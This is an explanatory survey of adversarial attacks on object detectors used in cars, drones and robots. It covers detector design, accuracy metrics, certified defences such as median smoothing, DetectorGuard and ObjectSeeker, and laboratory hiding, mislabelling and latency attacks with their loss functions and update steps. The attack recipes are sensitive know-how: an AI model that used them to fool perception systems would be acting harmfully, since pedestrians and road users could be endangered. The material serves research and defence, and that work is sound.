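# Adversarial inputs to object detectors in safety-critical systems, and whether secure development guidance reduces the risk

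## Object detectors, adversarial inputs and secure development guidance

An object detector is a machine-learning model that takes a camera image and returns a list of the objects in it. Each entry has a rectangle around the object (the box), a class such as "pedestrian" or "stop sign", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Cars, drones, robots and surveillance systems run detectors many times a second and act on the results. An adversarial input is one that somebody has deliberately altered to make a model give a wrong output. For a detector, this could be an image file with slightly changed pixels, a printed pattern on a T-shirt, or a light shone at a road sign. Secure development guidance is advice, mostly from government agencies and standards bodies, on how to build AI systems that resist this and other attacks.

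### How a detector turns an image into a list

An image classifier assigns one label to a whole picture by computing a probability for each class and choosing the highest. This works for a photograph of a single cat, but a street may contain eleven cars and a cyclist, and a vehicle must locate each one. An object detector therefore outputs a list of labelled boxes, whose length varies with the scene. This allows errors that a classifier can't make, since a box can be in the wrong place and the list can have too many or too few entries.

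Most detectors handle the varying length of their output by scoring a large, fixed number of candidate boxes, nearly all of them empty, and then discarding most of them. Designs differ in where the candidates come from and how the extra ones are removed.

One-stage detectors locate and classify objects in a single pass through the network. *You Only Look Once* (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015) introduced the best-known family, YOLO. The first version resizes the image to 448 by 448 pixels and divides it into a grid of 7 by 7 cells. For each cell, the network outputs two boxes and one set of class probabilities, which makes 98 boxes per image, whatever the image shows. Each box has four numbers for position and size and a fifth for confidence. Training pushes the confidence towards the probability that the box contains an object, multiplied by how closely the box fits it. The final score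 for a class is the confidence multiplied by the class probability, so a box with confidence 0.8 in a cell with a "car" probability of 0.9 scores 0.72 as a car. The system ran at 45 images a second on a single graphics card.

Two-stage detectors first find regions that might contain an object, then classify them. In *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015), a small network slides over a coarse map of image features and evaluates nine reference boxes ("anchors") at each position, in three sizes and three shapes. A typical image of 1000 by 600 pixels has about 20,000 anchors. The network gives each an "objectness" score, the likelihood that it holds any object, and adjusts its edges. Removing near-duplicates leaves about 2,000 proposals, and a second network classifies the best and refines their boxes. This design was slower than YOLO, processing 5 images a second with the larger network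 that Ren and colleagues tried, but it was more accurate at the time. It also gives an attacker an extra target, because the second stage never examines a region that the first stage has dropped.

Transformer detectors use the neural-network architecture behind modern language models, in which every part of the input can influence every other part. *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020) introduced the first prominent one, DETR. It has 100 output slots, each of which gives either a box with a class or "no object". During training, an algorithm matches each real object to exactly one slot and penalises any other slot that predicts the same object, so the model learns to avoid duplicates. DETR matched the overall accuracy of a heavily tuned Faster R-CNN. It did better on large objects but worse on small ones, a drawback for systems that must spot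 distant pedestrians.

The detector families have since become more similar. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a current one-stage detector with two interchangeable output layers. The default layer emits at most 300 detections and needs no clean-up step, while the other produces 8,400 candidates and needs one. *RF-DETR* (Robinson, Robicheaux and colleagues, 2025) presents a transformer detector fast enough for real-time use and notes that most YOLO models still depend on the clean-up step.

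The number of candidates matters for security because an attacker who wants to hide a pedestrian has to lower the score of every candidate that covers her well enough to count. Raising the score of a single candidate is enough, in principle, to make the detector report a pedestrian who isn't there.

### Overlap, duplicates and average precision

The clean-up step and the standard accuracy score both use intersection over union (IoU), a measure of how well two boxes agree. IoU is the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover together. It runs from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical boxes. Suppose a car fills a box 100 pixels wide and 50 high, and a detector draws a box of the same size 20 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 80 × 50 = 4,000 square pixels and together cover 5,000 + 5,000 − 4,000 = 6,000, so their IoU is 0.67.

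Non-maximum suppression is the usual way to remove duplicates. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes how the procedure takes the highest-scoring box of a class and deletes every other box of that class whose IoU with it exceeds a set threshold. It then repeats this with the highest-scoring remaining box until none are left.

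For example, a detector might propose four "car" boxes in an image with two cars. The first scores 0.9 and fits the first car exactly. The second scores 0.8 and is on the same car, 20 pixels to the right. The third, on a billboard, scores 0.7, and the fourth, on the second car, scores 0.6. Suppression with a threshold of 0.5 removes the 0.8 box because its IoU with the 0.9 box is 0.67. An evaluator then goes through the remaining three boxes from highest to lowest confidence, updating precision (the share of reported boxes that are correct) and recall (the share of real cars found) after each one.

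| Score | Box lies on | Correct? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | first car | yes | 1/1 | 1/2 |
| 0.7 | billboard | no | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 0.6 | second car | yes | 2/3 | 2/2 |

Average precision (AP) is the area under the curve of precision against recall. The precision used at each level of recall is usually the highest achieved at that level or any higher one. Here, that precision is 1 for the first half of the recall range and 2/3 for the second half, so AP = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2/3 ≈ 0.83. Mean average precision (mAP) is the average of AP over classes.

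The older PASCAL VOC benchmark counts a box as correct at an IoU of 0.5. COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with labelled objects in 80 classes, averages scores over ten IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. *Probabilistic Object Detection* (2018) describes how COCO's procedure measures precision at 101 levels of recall. The shifted box above would pass four of COCO's ten thresholds. On COCO's ordinary images, with no attacker involved, the YOLO26 models score between 40.9 and 57.5 out of 100, and Robinson and colleagues report the first real-time detector to score above 60.

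AP is a poor measure of danger, as the two-car example shows. If an attacker hides the second car, recall cannot exceed one half and AP falls from 0.83 to 0.5. If the attacker instead leaves both cars visible and makes the detector report a nonexistent third car with a score of 0.95, AP also falls to 0.5. The missed car could cause a collision and the nonexistent one an emergency stop, but AP is the same in both cases. Oksuz, Cam and colleagues (2018) make the same criticism about ordinary errors in *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)*, using three hypothetical detectors that fail in quite different ways but all have an AP of 0.5.

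Average precision (AP) depends only on the order of a detector's confidence scores. An attack that cut every score to a tenth of its value would leave AP unchanged, but a car that ignores boxes scoring below 0.5 would then discard every detection. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) therefore treats AP as a way to compare algorithms, with limited information about how well a particular configuration performs.

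Many attack studies therefore report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's aim. This is closer to what a safety engineer wants to know, but each study sets its own definition of the aim. One definition that Nguyen and colleagues record counts a hiding attack as successful only if every box in the image disappears, although a person trying to walk past a camera unseen needs only their own box to disappear. AP is also calculated in different ways. *A Survey on Performance Metrics for Object-Detection Algorithms*, by Padilla, Netto and da Silva, shows that two common ways of interpolating the precision-recall curve give different results for the same detector. Percentages from different studies are rarely comparable unless someone has rerun the attacks under one set of rules.

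### Adversarial inputs, from classifiers to detectors

The idea of adversarial inputs comes from work on classifiers. In 2013 Battista Biggio and colleagues used a classifier's gradients, which measure how each part of the input affects the output, to alter malicious PDF files until the classifier labelled them harmless. Late that year Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that changes too small for a person to see could make deep networks mislabel an image, and that the same altered image often caused errors in a second, separately trained network.

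In December 2014 Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Szegedy offered an explanation. If part of a network computes a weighted sum of *n* pixel values, with weights of average size *m*, then changing each value by a tiny amount ε in whichever direction raises the sum will raise it by ε × *m* × *n*. An image has hundreds of thousands of pixel values, so the total increase can be large even though each pixel barely changes.

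The formal definition follows from this. Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*, write *x* for the image, *y* for the correct answer, θ for the model's parameters and *L* for the loss, the number that measures how wrong the model is. Training looks for the θ that makes *L* small. An attacker holds θ fixed and looks for a change δ to the image that makes *L* large:

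maximise *L*(*x* + δ, θ, *y*), with no pixel changed by more than ε

The limit ε is the perturbation budget. A result such as "the attack halves accuracy" means little unless ε is stated, because an attacker with an unlimited budget can paint the image black.

In a detector, *L* is normally a sum of separate terms for the class, the position of the box, and whether the box contains an object. An attacker can target any of these terms, which is the main reason attacks on detectors are more varied than attacks on classifiers. Winter and colleagues count Dense Adversary Generation, which Cihang Xie and colleagues published in 2017, among the first gradient-based attacks on object detection. It changes the labels that a detector assigns to objects in an image file. *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors* (2024) lists two more early attempts, by Lu and colleagues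 in 2017 and Song and colleagues in 2018. ShapeShifter, also from 2018, extended the problem to physical objects found on roads by producing altered stop signs that a detector misread.

### How researchers class the attacks

Researchers sort attacks first by the outcome the attacker wants. A hiding attack makes the detector miss an object that is there, and an appearing attack makes it report one that is not (many papers call these "vanishing" and "fabrication"). A mislabelling attack changes the class but leaves the box in place. A latency attack slows the detector by flooding it with false candidates, so that non-maximum suppression has far more boxes to compare. A detector with a fixed, short output list and no suppression step should be much less vulnerable to this. Some attacks have no specific aim beyond making the output as wrong as possible, and a few only shift the boxes.

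A patch that can hide an object from a detector cannot necessarily make the detector mislabel it. *When appearance and motion disagree* (2026) describes a test of a printable patch on the hull of an uncrewed boat, designed either to hide the boat from a camera or to make it look like a harmless vessel. When the attacker had full knowledge of the detector, the patch hid the boat in 6 of 33 images for a small YOLO model and in 8 of 35 for a large one. In 420 attempts, it never changed the boat's label from hostile to harmless.

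The same test varied what the attacker knew, another standard way to classify attacks. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model, including its parameters. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most submit images and see the outputs, and often builds the attack on a different model, the surrogate, hoping it will transfer to the target. Grey-box attacks fall in between, for instance when the attacker knows the architecture but not the parameters. On the boat images, grey-box attacks hid the boat 18 to 29 per cent of the time and black-box attacks at most 16.7 per cent, while a transformer detector that was not used to design the patch missed the boat only 5 to 8 per cent of the time. The test used too few images for the small differences to be meaningful, as the paper warns. White-box results are best read as an estimate of the worst case, and black-box results as closer to what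 an outsider could do to a product whose model is secret. Many products use openly published detectors, though, so their models may not be secret.

A digital attack changes the image file after the camera has produced it, so the attacker needs access to the system or its data. A physical attack changes the scene and requires only access to a street, but it has to keep working after printing and across changes in distance, viewing angle and weather, which don't affect a digital attack.

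Attacks also differ in how much of the image they change. Whole-image attacks alter every pixel, but only slightly, so that the change stays invisible. An adversarial patch is confined to one area, where it can alter the pixels as much as the attacker likes. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) describes a shift in research from whole-image attacks to patches, because patches are more practical. An attacker can put up a poster much more easily than they can adjust every pixel that a passing car's camera will record. Some attackers compute a new change for each image. Others look for a single "universal" change that works on any image, which is harder to find but more worrying because it needs no further access to the model.

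All of these attacks target a finished detector while it is in use. An attacker can also interfere during training by planting examples that teach the detector a hidden rule (a backdoor). The detector then works normally until a chosen trigger appears in view. According to *ODPure* (2026), backdoored detectors can mislabel an object, miss it or report one where there is none, so the outcomes match those of attacks on a finished model. The remedies differ because a developer can inspect training data and control its sources, but cannot control what strangers put in front of the camera.

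### Secure development guidance

Secure development guidance consists of official and industry documents on how to build security into an AI system from design to retirement. Most of it covers the development team's practices, such as analysing threats, controlling data, testing before release and monitoring afterwards. Comparatively little covers the mathematics inside the model, so a team could follow every recommendation and still ship a detector that misses anyone carrying a poster designed to fool it. The most direct test of whether the guidance makes detectors harder to fool would be to have the same people attack, with the same effort, detectors from teams that followed it and detectors from teams that did not. If the guidance helps, attacks should succeed less often against the first group, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary images.

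## Why perception in safety-critical systems is exposed, and what can be proved

### How tiny changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, traced adversarial inputs to the way tiny changes add up in a weighted sum. For example, a colour image of 640 by 640 pixels contains 640 × 640 × 3 = 1,228,800 values, each scaled to between 0 and 1. Suppose a detector computed a score as a weighted sum of these values, with weights that average 0.001 in absolute size. An attacker who knows the sign of each weight can raise the values with positive weights by 0.01 and lower the rest by 0.01. Each change is less than three of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file and raises the score by about 0.00001, but together they raise it by 0.01 × 0.001 × 1,228,800 ≈ 12.3.

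Detectors commonly convert a raw score into a confidence with an S-shaped function that maps −6 to about 0.002 and +6 to about 0.998. A shift of 12.3 in the raw score can therefore take a box from near-certain absence to near-certain presence, or back.

Random noise of the same size has almost no effect. If each value moves up or down by 0.01 at random, most of the changes cancel, and the typical shift grows only with the square root of the number of values: 0.01 × 0.001 × √1,228,800 ≈ 0.01. Goodfellow and colleagues found the same contrast in training. They attacked a network that reads handwritten digits by moving every pixel by a quarter of the brightness range in whichever direction increased the loss, and the network misread 89.4 per cent of the altered digits. Training on randomly perturbed digits barely helped, with error rates of 86.2 or 90.4 per cent depending on the type of noise,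 whereas training on the coordinated changes cut the error rate to 17.9 per cent.

The figure of 12.3 illustrates how small changes accumulate in one weighted sum, but it shouldn't be read as a prediction for any actual detector, because a real network is not a single weighted sum. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the sum is still a fair approximation near any given image, since modern networks are built from nearly linear parts, which are easier to train. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption and found that it fails. The networks it tested are exactly linear only within separate regions of the space of possible images. The path from an original image to its adversarial version crossed many of these regions, and tended to cross more than a path in a random direction did.

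### Predictive but fragile features

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) offer a rival explanation, in which the cause lies in the data. Training rewards a classifier for using any pattern that predicts the label, including patterns people can't see. In the two-class case, the label *y* is +1 or −1, and a feature is a number *f*(*x*) computed from the image *x*. The feature is useful if *y* × *f*(*x*) is positive on average. A useful feature is "non-robust" if that average drops below zero when an attacker makes the worst permitted change to each image. A model that relies on such a feature is accurate on ordinary images but easy to fool.

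Their main experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They altered each training image slightly until a standard classifier assigned it to a different, randomly chosen class, then relabelled the image with that class. To a person, the new labels looked wrong, with dogs labelled as cats. Yet a new classifier trained only on these images correctly identified 63.3 per cent of ordinary test images, compared with 10 per cent for guessing and 95.3 per cent after normal training. In a harder version, the new labels followed a fixed rule (every dog becomes a cat, say), so relying on visible shapes would consistently give the wrong answer. Accuracy was still 43.7 per cent. This result is better evidence, because faint traces of visible features could have helped a little in the random version.

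The linear argument explains why coordinated changes succeed where random noise of the same size fails. The features account better explains why attacks transfer between models, because separately trained models that learn the same fragile patterns will make the same mistakes. Ilyas and colleagues tested this with five network designs and found that attacks transferred most often to the designs that learned most from the mislabelled-looking images. Their account also implies that ordinary training, however good, will not remove the problem unless developers explicitly train models to rely less on fragile features.

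Researchers still disagree about how much the features account explains. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many fragile features are small parts of things people recognise, such as a cat's whiskers, rather than alien patterns in the data. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether fragile features are generally useful, because if they were, a model should be able to learn good representations from them alone. Ilyas and colleagues allowed for other causes, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one set of weights and use no predictive feature. Some adversarial examples probably use predictive features and others don't. The experiments of Ilyas and colleagues used classifiers, but detectors extract features with the same types of network, so there is little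 reason to expect them to be immune.

The arithmetic also suggests why a patch can work. Changing a small part of the image without limit can do damage comparable to changing the whole image within a tight limit. A patch of 64 by 64 pixels covers 1 per cent of the example image and contains 12,288 values. If the attacker could move each value by the full range from 0 to 1, the shift would again be 12.3. Real pixels start somewhere in between, so the available shift is smaller, perhaps half.

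### Why hiding requires more than inventing

*Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes how a detector first discards every candidate box whose score is below a threshold and only then removes duplicates. An attacker who wants to hide an object therefore has to push the score of every box that covers it below that threshold.

Suppose 20 candidate boxes cover a pedestrian, with scores from 0.92 down to 0.55, and the threshold is 0.5. Normally the detector outputs the 0.92 box and removes the other 19 as duplicates. If an attacker lowers only the top box's score to 0.3, the detector discards that box before it removes duplicates, so it outputs the next-highest-scoring box instead. To hide the pedestrian, the attacker must get all 20 scores below 0.5, but to make the detector report a pedestrian on an empty stretch of road, the attacker needs only one candidate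 above 0.5.

This doesn't show which attack is easier in practice. Neighbouring candidates are scored from mostly the same pixels, so a pattern that lowers one score tends to lower the others too. An invented object may also have to persist over several images before a vehicle's tracking software accepts it.

### Exposure in use

A car's camera accepts whatever light reaches it, and anyone at the roadside can alter that light with a poster, a sticker or a lamp. Most software, by contrast, receives its data through channels that somebody controls, such as a login page or a signed message. A manufacturer can have the camera sign each image cryptographically, which would expose tampering between the camera and the computer, but an unaltered image of an adversarial poster would also carry a valid signature.

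In *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, a review of 237 papers, Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri contrast this with older attacks on vehicles. They write that defences against fake GPS signals and forged messages on a car's internal network are relatively mature, while the shift to cameras has introduced a new class of weaknesses. Only 79 of the papers dealt specifically with autonomous systems and the rest came from computer vision in general, so much of what researchers know about these weaknesses comes from studying models outside the machines that use them.

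Keeping a product's model secret helps less than it might seem, because developers rarely build one from scratch. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues note that autonomous systems adopt general-purpose vision models, such as ResNet-50 and DINOv2, along with their known vulnerabilities. In *Safety in Embodied AI*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) similarly note that a weakness in a shared visual encoder, which converts images into numbers for other models to use, passes to every system built on it. An attacker can download the public model, spend weeks perfecting a pattern against it, and then take only the finished print outside. The attack may still fail, because developers usually retrain the public model on their own data and some designs resist attacks developed on other models. Winter and colleagues found that recent attacks on image files transferred poorly to transformer-based detectors.

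The defender has much less time than the attacker. At 30 images a second, a system has 33 milliseconds to process each one, during which a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels almost half a metre. A check that runs the detector a hundred times has to fit into that interval, or the manufacturer has to pay for more hardware.

People usually don't check a detector's output before the machine acts on it. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues describe systems that send this output directly to planning and control with little human oversight. They cite Tesla's driver-assistance systems as the best-known example of relying on cameras without radar or lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses), which leaves no independent distance sensor to check the cameras against. In newer "end-to-end" designs, a single network may turn images into steering commands without producing a list of objects that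 anyone could inspect. Li and colleagues describe a general pattern in which perception errors spread into reasoning, planning and action. Other components may catch some of these errors.

Ordinary testing gives little warning of this weakness. In the worked example, the attacker's shift of 12.3 is about 1,100 times the typical shift from random noise, so a tester who tried random changes would never find it. Goodfellow and colleagues compared such models to a "Potemkin village" because they work well on natural data but are exposed as fake on other inputs. Test drives have the same limitation, since they measure how often a system fails when nobody is trying to make it fail.

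### What can be proved

Testing with known attacks only partly measures the worst case, because a defence that stops all of them may still fail against a new one. A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within a stated limit can succeed, including an adaptive attack by someone who knows exactly how the defence works. Three such defences for detectors differ in the attacker they assume and in what they count as success.

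#### Median smoothing

Chiang and colleagues protect a detector against small changes spread over the whole image. Their method treats the detector as a sealed box and needs no retraining:

1. Make 2,000 copies of the image, add different random noise to each, and clean up each copy with a denoising network.
2. Run the detector on every copy.
3. Line up the 2,000 lists, so that boxes for the same object can be compared. The method groups boxes by class and by position on a 3 by 3 grid, sorts them within each group, and fills gaps with infinity.
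4. For each edge of each box, output the median over all the copies.

The median matters because a few absurd boxes can drag an average a long way and barely move a median. It also permits a neat proof. Let ε be the largest total change the attacker may make, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all values, and let σ be the standard deviation of the added noise. Whatever the attacker does, the new median must lie between two percentiles of the outputs for the original image:

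lower percentile = Φ(−ε/σ), upper percentile = Φ(ε/σ)

Here Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*. Chiang and colleagues used ε = 0.36 and σ = 0.25, so ε/σ = 1.44 and the percentiles are about 7.5 and 92.5. If the left edge of a car's box is at pixel 200 at the lower percentile and at pixel 206 at the upper one, no permitted attack can move the median edge outside that range. The method bounds all four edges, tries the 16 combinations of extreme positions, and certifies the box if all of them have an intersection over union with the true box above 0.5. The class must also be the same at both percentiles. If the detector misses the car in more than about 7.5 per cent of the noisy copies, the upper bound becomes infinite and the method cannot guarantee that the box will remain.

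The percentiles are estimated from a sample, so each bound holds with 99.999 per cent confidence rather than certainty. The method also limits how many boxes an attacker could add, so it gives some protection against appearing attacks.

The guarantee is weak because ε is small. Spread evenly over the 640 by 640 image, a total change of 0.36 allows about 0.0003 per value, less than a tenth of one brightness level. The coordinated change of 0.01 per value from the earlier example has a total size of 11, about 30 times the limit. Turning a single pixel from black to white also exceeds the limit, so the guarantee doesn't protect against a patch. Running the detector 2,000 times per image is also not feasible in a moving car, and Chiang and colleagues said the certified accuracy was far below what real applications need.

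#### DetectorGuard

*DetectorGuard* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) assumes a more realistic attacker, who can change the pixels inside one patch in any way but can't change any others. The system runs an ordinary detector alongside a cruder network that only estimates where objects are.

The second network is hard to attack because each of its features depends on a window of only 33 by 33 pixels. A patch can corrupt only the features whose windows overlap it. For a patch of 32 by 32 pixels on an image of 416 by 416, those features span at most 8 rows and 8 columns of a 48 by 48 grid. The system also resets negative evidence to zero, so a corrupted feature can fail to contribute evidence for an object but can't cancel the evidence from other features. The system then adds up the evidence in overlapping areas to map where objects seem to be, without identifying them.

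A final step compares the map with the ordinary detector's boxes. Where a box overlaps a marked area, the system treats that area as accounted for. If a large cluster of marks remains without a box, the system raises an alert. If the detector reports a box where the map is blank, the system accepts the box, because the cruder network often misses objects.

To certify an object, Xiang and Mittal consider every permitted position of the patch and set all the evidence it could corrupt to zero, the worst a hiding attack can do. If enough evidence remains inside the object's box for every position, the system is guaranteed to either detect part of the object or raise an alert.

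The "or" matters because an alert is useful in a car with an attentive driver but less so in a drone with no pilot. The system also gives some false alerts on ordinary images, and since nothing limits *positive* evidence, a patch could be designed to trigger them. The guarantee doesn't cover the object's class or appearing attacks. For the latter, Xiang and Mittal suggest an additional classifier but offer no proof. They defend the focus on hiding by arguing that a car that mistakes another car for a pedestrian can still stop. That is reasonable for obstacles but not for road signs, where the class is what matters. They propose rechecking signs with a separate robust classifier.

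#### ObjectSeeker

*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) covers up the patch instead of issuing alerts. Because the defender doesn't know the patch's location or size, the method draws 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the image and, for each line, blanks out first one side and then the other. This gives 120 partly blanked images. Whenever the blank side contains the whole patch, the attacker cannot influence what the detector finds on the other side.

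For example, a lorry might span pixels 200 to 440 of a 640-pixel-wide image, with a patch on its side from pixel 360 to pixel 424. One of the lines falls at pixel 357. Blanking out everything to the right of that line removes the patch and leaves about 65 per cent of the lorry visible, which is often enough for an ordinary detector to recognise it.

The system then has to merge up to 121 sets of boxes, including those from the original image, without creating a new weakness that the attacker can exploit. It drops a box from a blanked image if more than 60 per cent of its area lies inside a box of the same class from the original image. It groups the remaining boxes and replaces each group with one box that encloses it.

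An attacker might try to exploit the dropping rule by planting a decoy box, but the proof limits what this can achieve. Suppose the detector draws a box exactly around the visible 65 per cent of the lorry. A decoy can remove that box only by covering more than 60 per cent of it, which is more than 39 per cent of the lorry (0.6 × 65). So either the original box remains, or another box labelled "lorry" covers more than 39 per cent of the vehicle. If a suitable box exists for every permitted position of the patch, the lorry is certified.

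ObjectSeeker runs without any information about the patch, but each certificate applies only to a stated size, shape and set of positions, such as any square covering 1 per cent of the image. The patch must also leave enough of the object visible to recognise, so patches on the object itself are the hardest case. For such patches covering 1 per cent of the image, Xiang and colleagues could certify detection with the correct class for fewer than a quarter of objects.

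Assuming a single patch is a strong assumption, since an attacker can print two. With one at each end of the lorry, there may be no line that leaves a useful part of it clean. Xiang and colleagues tried blanking out two areas at once, which multiplies the number of detector runs, and certified some objects against two patches of half the size. This was a feasibility trial that checked only 200 images and one in 2,500 of the possible pairs of positions, so it does not provide a full guarantee.

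Both patch defences also use a weak criterion for a successful detection. In the main ObjectSeeker results, any overlap with the object counts, even if the box is far too big. A "lorry" box filling the entire image would satisfy the guarantee, but the vehicle could not use it to locate the lorry. Xiang and colleagues offer a stricter version that requires the box to fit the object reasonably well, but it covers only patches well away from the object.

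Both procedures require the object's true box, so the certificates come from labelled test images. A car on the road has no such labels. Its manufacturer can report what share of test objects the proof covered, but the car can't determine whether the proof would cover the pedestrian in front of it.

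## Laboratory attacks on image files and training data

Researchers usually edit image files to measure how badly an unprotected detector can fail, because they can set every pixel exactly and repeat the test thousands of times. The results show how wrong a detector's output can become, but they give little idea of how often anyone would manage the same attack on the road, which would require access to a car's image data.

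### Training in reverse

Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *TOG*, showed that one procedure can hide objects, invent them or mislabel them. They started from the loss that trains YOLOv3, a one-stage detector:

loss = object term + *a* × empty term + *b* × location term + class term

Training compares the detector's candidate boxes with a list of the objects in the image. The object term penalises low confidence in boxes that should contain an object, and the empty term penalises high confidence in boxes that should not. A box that should be empty but has confidence *C* adds −ln(1 − *C*), which is 0.1 when *C* is 0.1 and 2.3 when *C* is 0.9. The location term adds up squared errors in each box's centre, width and height, and the class term penalises wrong class probabilities. The constants *a* and *b* set the balance between the terms.

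The attack adjusts the image instead of the model's weights, usually after replacing the true list of objects with one that the attacker wants:

1. Run the detector on the current image and compute the loss against the attacker's list.
2. Compute the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss would change if each pixel value rose.
3. Move every value by a fixed step α in whichever direction lowers the loss.
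4. If a value is now more than ε from its original, return it to the nearest permitted value.
5. Repeat.

In symbols, with Π for the correction in step 4 (the projection onto the perturbation budget):

*x*ₜ₊₁ = Π[*x*ₜ − α × sign(∂*L*/∂*x*ₜ)]

Chow and colleagues used ten rounds, with a change per round (α) of 0.008 and a maximum total change (ε) of 0.031, or about 8 of the 255 brightness steps. A pixel value that starts at 0.500 and keeps moving down reaches 0.476 after three rounds. The fourth round would take it to 0.468, which is below the limit of 0.469, so the projection returns it to 0.469. It stays there unless the gradient changes direction.

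The attacker's list determines the outcome. A hiding attack uses an empty list, so the object, location and class terms disappear and the remaining empty term pushes the confidence of every box towards zero. A mislabelling attack keeps the detector's original boxes but swaps the classes, such as changing a stop sign to an umbrella. The object and location terms then hold the boxes in place while the class term changes the labels. An appearing attack keeps the original list but reverses the direction of the steps, so that the loss rises. Nearly all candidate boxes are empty, so raising their confidence is an easy way to raise the loss, and the detector reports objects all over the image.

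The results below are mAP scores on PASCAL VOC. SSD is another one-stage detector, here with input images 512 pixels wide.

| Detector | No attack | Hiding | Appearing | Mislabelling (least likely class) | Universal hiding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 83.4 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 14.2 |
| SSD | 79.8 | 9.9 | 8.3 | 0.8 | 46.2 |

The universal attack, which adds the same pattern to every image, was weaker, but almost all of its computation is done before the attack. On a smaller version of YOLOv3, Chow and colleagues spent eight hours computing the pattern and could then add it to an image in about a thousandth of a second. Computing a separate hiding pattern for each image took 0.37 seconds, which is too slow for live video.

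Two-stage detectors pose an extra problem for an attacker, because changing the image also changes which regions the first stage proposes, and the second stage might classify the new regions correctly. *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2017) had already addressed this problem with an attack called Dense Adversary Generation, which used only class scores. The attack assigned a random wrong class to every region that the first stage of Faster R-CNN proposed. It then changed the image in rounds to raise the wrong class's score and lower the right one's, each time working only on the regions that the detector still classified correctly. To deal with new regions, Xie and colleagues loosened the removal of duplicates while building the attack, which raised the number of regions from about 300 to about 3,000. Any new region was then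 likely to lie within a few pixels of one they had already attacked.

An attack by Xie and colleagues lowered the mAP scores of four versions of Faster R-CNN from between 58.7 and 72.1 to between 2.0 and 5.9. Within each pair of otherwise identical detectors, the one trained on more data ended up with the lower score. The attack set no fixed limit on the magnitude of the perturbation it added to an image, and stopped when every region was wrong or after 150 rounds. To check that the perturbation's pattern mattered and not just its magnitude, they shuffled its rows and columns. One detector scored 69.1 without the perturbation, 5.9 with the original and 68.7 with the shuffled version.

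### Overloading the clean-up step

The number of comparisons in non-maximum suppression can grow with the square of the number of candidate boxes. If *n* boxes of one class don't overlap, the procedure compares the first with the *n* − 1 others, the second with the remaining *n* − 2, and so on, for a total of *n*(*n* − 1)/2 comparisons. That is about 5,000 for 101 boxes and 180 million for 19,000.

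Daedalus, an early attack on this step, was designed to fill the output with false objects by shrinking the candidate boxes until they overlap too little for suppression to remove them. *Phantom Sponges* (Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues, 2022) uses the same weakness to slow the detector, with a universal pattern trained on a three-term loss. One term raises the confidence of rejected candidates, but only to the detector's threshold, because a candidate that barely passes takes as much time to process as one that passes easily. Another shrinks the boxes, and the third preserves the original detections so that nobody notices the attack.

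Slowing a detector by adding candidate detections conflicts with preserving its original ones. When Shapira and colleagues made no attempt to preserve the original detections, about 19,200 candidates reached the suppression step, but the detector found only 18 per cent of the objects it had found before. When they gave more weight to preserving them, 13,800 candidates reached that step and the detector found 56 per cent of the objects. The version they recommend increased processing time by 45 per cent and preserved 77 per cent of the original detections. In a separate video test, the attack cut the processing rate from about 40 images a second to about 16.

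Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, collect later results that suggest the danger is smaller. An attack called Groundswell raised the number of candidates from 101 to about 19,000, but total processing time rose only from 15.2 to 41.4 milliseconds, because a graphics card makes many comparisons at once and the network's own running time doesn't change.

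In EVADE, Monteuuis and colleagues tested four of these attacks on 15 YOLO models. The attacks did not transfer between YOLO versions or model sizes, and universal patterns stopped working when the images came from a different collection, even another set of driving scenes. They concluded that no attack could produce enough candidates to delay the output by 100 milliseconds when suppression ran on a graphics card. On an ordinary processor, the delay could reach two seconds for YOLOv5, which passes up to 25,000 candidates to suppression, but stayed under half a second for YOLOv8, which passes up to 8,000. These delays are estimates because they timed suppression on artificial boxes instead of running every attack on every machine.

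One popular safeguard limits the detector to ten final detections. This shortens the output but doesn't reduce computation during non-maximum suppression, which has already finished by then. To reduce that computation, the limit has to apply to the candidates that enter suppression.

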